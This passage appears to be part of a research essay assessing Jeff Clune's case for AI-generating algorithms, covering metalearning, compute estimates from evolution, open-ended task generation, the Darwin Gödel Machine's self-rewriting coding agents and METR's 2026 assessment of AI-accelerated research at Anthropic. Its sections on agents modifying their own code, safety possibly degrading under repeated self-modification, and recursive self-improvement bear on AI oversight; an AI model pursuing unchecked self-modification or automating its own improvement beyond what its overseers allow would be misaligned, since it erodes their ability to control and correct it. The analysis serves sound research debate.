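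In all these cases, the search filled a gap in a system that people had designed, though the size of the gap varies widely. In 2021 John Co-Reyes and colleagues searched for a loss function in a space that they had deliberately made wide enough to include known algorithms, and one search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method. By one rough estimate, their best loss function contained at most 104 bits of information, as much as thirteen typed characters. The program around it ran to thousands of lines, so it would be odd to say that the machine had designed that learner.

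Update rules stored in a network's weights are harder to dismiss. A standard LSTM as large as VeLO's has more than a million weights in its recurrent connections alone. Nobody could have written those by hand, and they are hard to read. But VeLO still depends on gradients from backpropagation, and DiscoRL depends on an agent architecture that people chose.

The premise therefore has good support for one component, the update rule in reinforcement learning. Learned optimisers and searched architectures have made smaller or less reliable gains over the best human designs. Goldie and colleagues also found a severe lack of studies that compare different ways of metalearning an algorithm, so it is difficult to say which kinds of search deserve more computation. Clune's conclusion requires a search to produce a complete learner that beats the systems people build, and no search has done this yet.

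### Whether the space contains a general learner

Clune argues that evolution shows an automated process can produce general intelligence. A process with no understanding turned simple replicators into the human mind, so he concludes that an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) is the only approach we know can work.

Evolution also suggests that a general learner may have a fairly short description. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, too little to specify separately the strength of each of the brain's more than 100 trillion connections. Much of what genes provide must therefore be a way to learn. However, cells and the surrounding world supply a lot that the genome leaves out.

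The evolution of human intelligence shows only that evolution can produce intelligence, not how likely it is to do so. People would observe this one success even if evolution failed to produce intelligence on nearly every other planet, because they could only find themselves on a planet where it had produced them. Evolution also searched among living bodies, whereas an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) would probably search among artificial neural networks.

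Two theoretical results help to close that last gap. A recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine proved that MAML is similarly expressive, so that a suitable network and starting weights, followed by gradient descent, can approximate any learning algorithm. Kirsch gives a definition that makes it clearer what this covers. A supervised learning algorithm is a function that takes a set of examples and a new input x′ and returns a prediction y′,

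({(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N)}, x′) → y′,

and whose predictions improve as the number of examples grows. If human learning is a kind of computation, a large enough network can represent it.

But being able to represent a learner doesn't mean being able to find it. Suppose a learner sees the answers to ten yes-or-no questions and has to predict the answer to an eleventh. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a prediction procedure gives a yes or a no for each. A table with 1,024 entries can therefore represent every possible procedure, including the best one, but there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to fill in the table, or about 10³⁰⁸, far too many to find the best one by trying them all.

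A search of such a space can succeed only if better candidates score higher and small changes to them lead to candidates that are better still. In an example Clune borrows from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, anyone who tried to breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting those with the best IQ test scores would get no guidance, because every bacterium would fail. Scores can also be misleading. The microwave oven came out of radar research, and engineers rewarded only for heating food a little faster each year would probably never have invented it.

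Experiments with small networks already show a gap between what a network can represent and what training finds. On a problem with fifty slot machines, Duan and colleagues' network could represent a better strategy than the one its outer loop found. MAML's theoretical power has also been of little use, because such methods mostly reuse features in practice, as Kirsch notes.

Researchers can make the search easier by narrowing the space they search, but they may exclude what they are looking for. MetaGenRL could not represent DDPG, a stronger algorithm, so no amount of further searching would have found it.

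The learner also has to run at a usable speed. A network that can only multiply matrices could still learn to sort a list or look up a record, but it might do so much more slowly than ordinary code. Estimates of the slowdown range from less than tenfold, if people choose the network's basic operations well, to many orders of magnitude. The theorems don't account for speed. Clune's argument requires that a general learner fast enough to use exists in a space small enough to search. No theorem guarantees this, and evolution has produced only one example, after a search of billions of years.

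## Whether the search could be afforded, and where its tasks would come from

Even if a machine's search space contains a general learner, finding it may take too much computation, because the outer loop has to train each learner before scoring it. Suppose the outer loop takes 10,000 steps and gives 100 versions of the learner a full training run at each step, for a total of a million runs. With 1,000 processors each handling one run at a time, the search would take about six weeks if a run lasted an hour and 83 years if it lasted a month.

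Clune notes that the amount of computation this takes limits how hard the training tasks can be, how long each can last and how many outer steps can be run. Length matters most for a general learner, because testing whether it can master a profession in a year requires the outer loop to give it a year's worth of experience.

### Cutting the number of full runs

When gradients are available, they save the most computation. If the outer loop adjusts 1,000 numbers and can only test changes one at a time, it needs 1,001 runs to estimate every slope. Backpropagation through a single run gives all 1,000 slopes for a few times the computation of the run itself. But it needs the run's intermediate steps, which is why DiscoRL backpropagates through only a short window. It also gives no slope for a choice such as the number of layers.

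Early stopping drops weak candidates before they finish training. For example, a search could train 1,000 candidates for 1% of a full run, the best 100 for 10% and the best ten to the end. Each stage uses as much computation as ten full runs, so the search uses the equivalent of 30 full runs instead of 1,000. But early stopping can also discard candidates that start slowly, like the learning rate of 1.9 that looked poor after one step and was the best after a hundred.

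Testing designs on small proxies also saves computation. A model with a tenth of the weights, trained on a tenth of the data, needs about a hundredth of the computation. If this saving and the one from early stopping both held in full, the million runs would take about as much computation as 300 full runs. But ASI-Arch's best small designs were often not its best larger ones, so some of the saved computation would be needed to check the results at full size.

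A search can also avoid some training altogether. Clune mentions surrogate models, which predict a design's score from the scores of earlier designs. He also describes Generative Teaching Networks, which produce artificial training data. A network trained on their data learned to recognise handwritten digits four times as fast as one trained on real digits, though the artificial images were unrecognisable to people. Better data of this kind would make every candidate quicker to test.

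Finally, all the candidates can start from the same pretrained model, so the whole search needs only one large training run. This probably saves the most compute for language models. Every candidate also inherits an architecture and knowledge from the manual path.

These savings have made it possible to search for single components, though VeLO still took 4,000 TPU-months. Searching for a complete general learner is a much larger task, and evolution is the only process known to have produced such a learner.

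### The price of repeating evolution

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation evolution used. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an enormous effect on the economy, which is not quite the same as general intelligence. The calculation multiplies two numbers:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra's estimate uses the time since animals with neurons appeared, about 600 million years, and the amount of computation in all animal brains at a typical moment. For the amount of computation, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, and that each brain performed 10,000 operations a second.

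The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Developers rarely publish such figures, so newer models may have used more. Repeating evolution would take 200 trillion runs of that size. Epoch AI reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the gap would close in about 20 years, but nobody knows whether the growth can last that long.

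Cotra thought evolution was a poor guide to how much computation would be needed and also made lower estimates, all based on the methods of 2020. Several depend on the "horizon", roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well.

| Basis of the estimate | Median number of operations | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20 thousand |
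| Learner with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 6 million |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 60 million |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of days to years | 10³⁸ | 200 billion |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion |

Metalearning belongs near the bottom of the table if the skill to be learned is mastering new subjects over months or years. Even a small share of such tasks accounts for most of the computation. If 1% of the training examples last a year and the rest last a second, the average example lasts about 315,000 seconds.

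The genome row is the most favorable to Clune's argument, since it assumes that a search can find a short description of a learner, as evolution did. Cotra doubted this because, by the same reasoning, about $2.25 million should have been enough to metalearn a system that picks up new video games quickly, and in 2020 no such system existed. Her objection is somewhat weaker now that DeepMind's Adaptive Agent has learned unfamiliar simulated games on a human timescale.

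The evolution estimate is also shaky. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies, surroundings and DNA, and Cotra spent less time on it than on any of the others. Sempere (2022) points out in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* that Cotra gave it a weight of only 10% in the final forecast. Sempere disputes how Cotra derived the estimate but accepts that rerunning evolution, or using as much computation, would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as people.

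### One success on one planet

That last step assumes that evolution would usually succeed. If intelligence arises on only one Earth-like planet in a million, a search that copied evolution might need a million attempts, or 10⁴⁷ operations in total. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) consider the possibility that only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces intelligence. Our existence can't rule this out, since people could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had succeeded.

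Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. The self-indication assumption favours theories on which more observers like us exist. If two theories seem equally likely at first, but intelligence arises on 1,000 planets under one and on a single planet under the other, this principle makes the first theory 1,000 times as likely as the second. It therefore strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily. Shulman and Bostrom expect some people to object to reaching this conclusion with hardly any evidence from biology.

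Under a rival principle, the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all observers. This gives no such bonus, so we need evidence that isn't guaranteed by our own existence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a small wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory and tool use independently, as did crows, and our existence didn't depend on either of them doing so. This evidence is limited because all these animals inherited neurons from the same source, and an octopus's brain may work in a way that cannot develop into anything like a human's.

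The timing of evolution provides more evidence. Suppose intelligence needs n "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the Earth's whole habitable life. The chance of completing all n within a time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. The Earth may stay habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, and people appeared with about 1.1 billion left. Among planets where intelligence does evolve, the share on which it evolves at least this early is therefore

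(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ.

With seven hard steps, this probability is 21%, a figure Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson. With twenty, it would be about 1%, so there were probably not many hard steps. The same model makes it unlikely that more than one came after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, and even a single step could have been almost impossible.

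Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection doesn't cripple the argument from evolution. That seems fair for the period after nervous systems appeared, but the objection does mean that 10⁴¹ operations is not a safe upper limit for a blind search.

### What engineers could leave out

The usual reply is that nobody needs to copy evolution. Much of natural selection acted on traits such as metabolism and resistance to parasites, which a computer doesn't need. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Cotra adds that populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a noisy test of ability, because a clever animal can die by accident.

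Machine learning is already far more efficient than evolution at producing some skills. By Cotra's figures, training Grok 4 used as much computation as about 50 seconds of evolution. If machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, Grok 4 would hardly be more capable than the first animals with neurons. The comparison favors machine learning, however, because Grok 4 learned from text written by people whom evolution had already produced.

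The possible saving in computation is very uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate for simulating evolution works out at between about 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, depending mainly on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. They write that better methods might reduce this by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they see no good basis for choosing between these figures. They doubt the savings would make simulated evolution feasible.

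Their doubts may prove too pessimistic, as Cotra's forecast did. Cotra expected effective computation, which counts better methods as well as more hardware, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, it grew 10.7-fold a year, mostly because methods improved faster than expected. But these methods were for training ordinary models, and would not necessarily reduce the computation an outer loop needs.

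Whether the search is affordable therefore depends on how much of the design people supply. Searching for one component, with small proxies and gradients, is already affordable, but searching for a whole learner from almost nothing is not, and no one knows how far its cost would fall. Many of the savings also assume that engineers can select learners with better tests of ability than survival, so the search needs good tasks as well as computers.

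### Fitting the tasks too closely

A learner can get good at learning its training tasks but stay poor at learning anything else. Testing it on held-out tasks catches only part of this problem. In the formal scheme that Hoppmann and Scholz describe, all the tasks in a distribution normally have the same input format and duration. A learner trained on some animal pictures and tested on others may pass easily, but the test doesn't show whether it could learn to tell birds apart by their songs.

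Earlier experiments showed this kind of overfitting. Networks trained on linked slot machines did worse on independent ones, and VeLO was unstable on a language model much larger than the networks it was trained on. Training on more varied tasks helps, as Kirsch and colleagues found with scrambled digits. But variety alone isn't enough. Training on random programs barely improved performance on tasks such as arithmetic.

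The no-free-lunch theorems seem to make the problem hopeless. Suppose a task consists of three yes-or-no questions, and the learner has seen that the first two answers are "yes". If all eight possible sets of answers are equally common, the third answer is as likely to be "no" as "yes", so a learner that expects the pattern to continue will be right only half the time. The same reasoning applies to any number of questions and any learning method. Averaged over all possible tasks, no learner does better than guessing on questions whose answers it hasn't seen.

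The theorems imply that a learner must make assumptions about its tasks, and that an outer loop can only supply assumptions that suit the tasks it trains on. They don't rule out general intelligence, because the tasks people care about are a tiny and unusual part of all possible ones. Of all possible lists of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, fewer than one in 10²⁹ could come from a computer program of 900 bits or less. The rest are practically random, and no one expects an intelligent being to predict them. The theorems apply to people too, and people still learn a great deal because the world has regularities. A machine would need training tasks that share those regularities.

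### Why rewarding intelligence can mislead a search

Clune thinks a plan to generate whatever tasks make learners more intelligent would fail, even if people could agree on a measure of intelligence. As in his examples of the bacteria and the microwave oven, a score may give early candidates no guidance or may reward steps in the wrong direction.

Clune accepts that aiming at a goal works when a learner is already close to it. For distant goals, he prefers open-ended search, which keeps producing and solving new challenges without a fixed goal. One early method, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that hasn't occurred before. A robot rewarded for reaching new places in a simulated San Francisco would have to learn to climb stairs and open doors. On some problems with misleading rewards, novelty search succeeds where aiming at the goal fails. But it doesn't reward doing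 anything well, so later methods keep the best performer for each kind of behaviour.

POET, which Clune and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this idea to the tasks themselves. Its tasks are obstacle courses for a simulated walking robot, and a list of numbers describes the hills, gaps and tree stumps in each course. POET works as follows:

1. It starts with an easy course and trains a network to control the robot there.
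2. Once the network does well enough, POET copies the course and changes it slightly.
3. It tries the existing networks on the new course and discards the course if it is too hard for all of them or too easy.
4. A copy of the best network starts training on the new course, while the original continues on the old one.
5. From time to time, POET tests networks on each other's courses and replaces any network that a newcomer beats.

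The last step matters because a network often gets stuck with a mediocre way of walking, and one trained on a different course may have learned a better one. In the POET team's experiments, training directly on the hardest courses that POET had solved was unsuccessful.

POET, however, could produce only obstacle courses, because the list of numbers that defines each environment cannot represent a door, a game of chess or a problem in mathematics. Clune proposed generating environments with a neural network instead, since a large enough recurrent network can in principle represent any of them. But the space of environments such a network could generate may be too large to search, and he had not settled what the generator should be rewarded for.

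### Generated worlds and problems

Newer generators can produce far more varied tasks. In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, a model that turns a written description into a world that a user or agent can explore. The worlds stay consistent for only a few minutes, and agents can take only a limited range of actions in them. DeepMind later reported that SIMA 2, an agent built on its language model Gemini, could improve by practising in such worlds, with Gemini proposing tasks and judging the results. This is much closer to Clune's third pillar than POET was. But the physics in a generated world can be inaccurate, and an agent trained there may learn the errors.

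*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by using short computer programs as tasks, because running a program shows whether an answer is right. One language model both invents the tasks and solves them. Some ask for a program's output, some for an input that gives a certain output, and some for the program itself. If the model solves a task in a share s of its attempts, the reward for inventing it is

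1 − s, or zero if s = 0.

A task scores 0.75 if the model solves it a quarter of the time, and zero if the model always or never solves it. As in POET, useful tasks are neither too easy nor too hard. This training raised the average score of a seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%, without using any mathematics problems written by people. The model had already been trained on a great deal of human mathematics and code, so the new training may mostly have taught it to use what it had already learned.

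### Human text as the task distribution

Perhaps a machine doesn't need to invent most of its tasks, because people have already written them down. Text contains proofs, recipes, arguments and computer code, and predicting the next word is a slightly different problem in each. Text also reflects the regularities of the real world, which random programs don't. Cotra describes the view that predicting text will account for most of the cost of training, because it gives a training signal at every word and builds concepts that transfer to other skills. On this view the relevant horizon is short, and the cost is near the top of the table.

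The opposing view is that learning a complex skill over months is itself a skill, and that a model has to be trained in it. Text mostly records what people learned and includes little of the trial and error that taught them. Cotra leaned towards this view at first but ended up very uncertain, and found that the question explained much of the disagreement about when transformative AI would arrive.

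Since 2020, human text has proved a better source of training than Cotra first expected. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI systems have moved from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours, and nobody trained them on anything like a year-long apprenticeship. But they still learn inefficiently from text. By Cotra's estimate, GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and later models have generally been trained on more.

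If human text is broad enough, general intelligence takes fewer resources to reach, but machines would have done less of the work, because people would have supplied the tasks as well as the transformer and the optimiser. *Absolute Zero* suggests a mixed route, in which a model learns from human text until it can invent useful problems for itself. This method works only where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for many things people learn, such as how to run a company or judge an argument.

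## Whether language models have become the designers

Clune's argument depends on machines designing a general learner before people build one by hand. In 2019 he thought this order was more likely, though he was very unsure. Since then, language models trained with hand-designed methods have started to write code and run experiments that improve AI, as in ASI-Arch and the sessions in which a model edits its own weights. The manual path has produced systems that can do some of the designing, and people disagree about what this means for the argument.

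Some think that using language models as designers fulfils Clune's plan. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Clune co-wrote, describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and presents it as a step towards AI-generating algorithms. On this view, it doesn't matter that people built the first designer, because Clune always expected people to supply some of the ingredients.

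Another view is that language models replace hypernetworks and metalearning as the route to general intelligence. Zhang and colleagues lean toward this view. They object that people have to design the space that metalearning searches, and that metalearning usually improves a learner but not the process that improves it. After years of work on metalearning, Kirsch also proposed language models as automated researchers.

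The distinction between manual and automatic design may also have become too blurred to be useful. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) asks what the "self" refers to. Recursive self-improvement usually means that an AI system improves itself and the improved system then makes further improvements, but companies define it differently, and some count any help from AI.

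### The Gödel machine

The strictest design for a self-improving machine comes from *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with an ordinary method for its task, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a second part that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and its utility, which is normally the total reward it can expect in its remaining time.

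The machine carries out a rewrite when it has proved that

u(rewrite now) > u(leave the code as it is and keep searching).

The right-hand side includes the value of rewrites the machine might find later. Suppose a rewrite would bring a total reward of 110, while the present code would earn 100 if it never changed. If further searching would lead to a rewrite worth 120 after allowing for the time spent, leaving the code alone for now is also worth 120. The machine then cannot prove that switching to the first rewrite is better, so it keeps searching. This is why Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, given the axioms and the original search method. A rewrite can also replace the part of the machine that searches for proofs.

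But the machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove is one. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real computer would run out of time before proving many of the others. Zhang and colleagues describe a more ordinary difficulty. An extra tool for running tests may help a coding agent in one setup but confuse it in another, and nobody has axioms from which to prove which will happen.

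### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with an experiment. Their agent consists of a language model and the Python code around it, which contains its tools, its instructions and the order in which it works. The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The search then ran for 80 rounds:

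1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child tries ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

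An agent is more likely to become a parent if it has a high score and few children. In a simplified version of this rule, the chance is proportional to the score divided by one plus the number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets 0.5/5 = 0.1, while one that scores 40% and has none gets 0.4, so the lower-scoring agent is four times as likely to become a parent.

Like POET, the system keeps mediocre candidates because they may lead to better ones. In one run, the best agent's lineage included two agents that scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have abandoned that lineage.

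The tests used SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
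| Agent evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the language model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

On Polyglot, the gain was 24 points on the tasks that guided the search but 16.5 points on the whole benchmark. Picking winners on a small set of tasks usually produces such a gap. The transfer results are better evidence of general improvement, although the gain when transferring from Polyglot to SWE-bench was small.

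The changes were sensible engineering. Later agents could view selected lines of a file and replace short passages, whereas the first agent had handled whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. The evolved agents did about as well as the best verified open-source agent on SWE-bench and much better than Aider, an established hand-designed agent, on Polyglot. They did not match the best proprietary agents.

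To test whether the agents had become better at improving themselves, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent made every change. Its gains soon levelled off, and the full system ended up ahead. This is some evidence of recursive improvement, but the result is expensive to repeat because a run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and a lot of paid model use.

### What stayed fixed

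The system improved the code around a language model that Anthropic had trained by conventional means. It did not change the model's weights, the update rule that had trained it, or its architecture, which are the three things that hypernetworks, metalearning and architecture search try to produce. When Zhang and colleagues substituted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent's score rose by another 9.5 points, a gain that came from Anthropic's training. In principle an agent could rewrite the training code of its own model, but the researchers left this for future work because it would take so much computation.

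People had also fixed the benchmark and the rules for the archive and for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the agents steadily worse in that respect. They ran the agents in isolated environments and found no harmful behaviour.

Later systems guide the search differently or let it change more of itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* itself uses a language-model agent to design learnable optimisers, the family to which VeLO belongs. Metalearning remains in this approach, but the language model does some of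 the work that people used to do to set it up.

### Recursive

Clune is now trying to put these ideas into practice as a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a company that launched in May 2026 with $650 million in funding. *Recursive Superintelligence*, an article by GV, one of the company's lead investors, sums up the thesis as "AI is code, and now AI can code". The company plans to build systems that find their own limitations, write their own benchmarks, run experiments and change their own code, starting with AI research. Four of its employees worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine with Clune.

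Its chief executive, Richard Socher, defines recursive self-improvement strictly. According to NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*, he says that the ideas, their implementation and their testing must all be automatic, and that one AI improving another is merely improvement. Astra's edits to Qwen would not meet this definition. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer, but it could not write its own benchmark or retrain its model.

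Neither article reports an experimental result from Recursive. The size of the investment shows what Recursive's backers expect, which is weak evidence that the method will work.

### How much AI research AI does

The largest experiment in automated AI research is happening inside the companies that build the leading models, and most of the figures come from those companies. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its model research and development. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share of tasks also doesn't measure how much each one matters. For example, deciding what to train next affects all the other tasks but may count as only one among hundreds.

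Earlier measures were cruder. In June, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged, and that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a more relevant test, each new model has to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, but notes that all these figures are unaudited.

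METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, gave an outside assessment in November. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the main conclusions. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, though the uncertainty is wide (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8).

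METR's estimate is higher than what Anthropic had been telling the public, partly because it includes newer, unreleased models. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a figure of at least 1.5. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

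The doubling is far from certain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers.

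Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Salvaggio distrusts the timing, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and calls the report commissioned. METR does not accept payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

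Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

AI can make individual employees much faster while speeding up the company much less. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work on a project 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest, such as waiting for training runs. The project then takes about half as long as before (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5).

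### Whether the improvement sustains itself

AI progress is self-sustaining only if each improvement in AI produces another that is at least as large. Even a reliable doubling of research speed would not show this, because AI could double the speed and then add nothing further.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI makes research 0.5% more productive, and that a 1% rise in research productivity improves AI by 1%. The product of the two elasticities is 0.5, so an initial improvement of 1% leads to further improvements of 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, for a total of about 2%. If the product were 1.2, the improvements would grow, from 1% to 1.2% to 1.44% and so on. A realistic model needs several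 such loops, because AI also affects things like the supply of computing power.

In September, a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, based on existing data, suggested that the loops were too weak to sustain an acceleration but were getting stronger. METR later attributed most of the recent acceleration, perhaps 80%, to the use of AI, which supports the finding that the loops were getting stronger. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Cunningham works at METR.

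It is less clear whether faster research will keep speeding up progress, because the gain may be only temporary if each new improvement is harder to find than the last. METR saw no strong sign that improvements are getting harder to find, and no shortage of data or computing likely to stop progress within 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in its conclusion. thezvi is more alarmed and argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes the tasks still left to people will be as easy to automate as those AI already does.

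METR's findings leave open whether language models have become the designers. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, not by working entirely on its own. Infobae reports that METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

Agents can already do well on at least one research problem that people defined for them. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes an Anthropic experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers made modest progress in about a week, while agents working for a combined 800 hours came close to solving the problem. Anthropic reported this result itself, and the human and machine hours are hard to compare. Because people set the problem, the experiment doesn't show whether agents could choose a good research question themselves.

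### Who counts as the designer

Language models have so far only partly fulfilled Clune's argument. They can design components and improve the programs that surround them, but at Anthropic they still mostly assist people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

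The claim that language models replace metalearning is more plausible for the search for learning rules than for the rules it finds. A language model can propose an update rule without first practising on thousands of tasks, and it can draw on published research. However, it can't simply write down a rule like VeLO's, which consists of many trained weights. It could write and run the outer loop that trains such a rule, but it would then be using metalearning as a tool.

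Clune's prediction about which path will reach general intelligence first is now harder to judge. If the first general intelligence were a transformer trained with an optimiser that Claude invented while people chose the experiments, supporters of either path could claim the success. A more informative test is how the work would change if either people or AI were removed. If McCandlish's summary is right, the most important parts of model training would stop without people. If the pace of Anthropic's model improvement has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing AI would still leave the company working at about 1.2 times its original pace.
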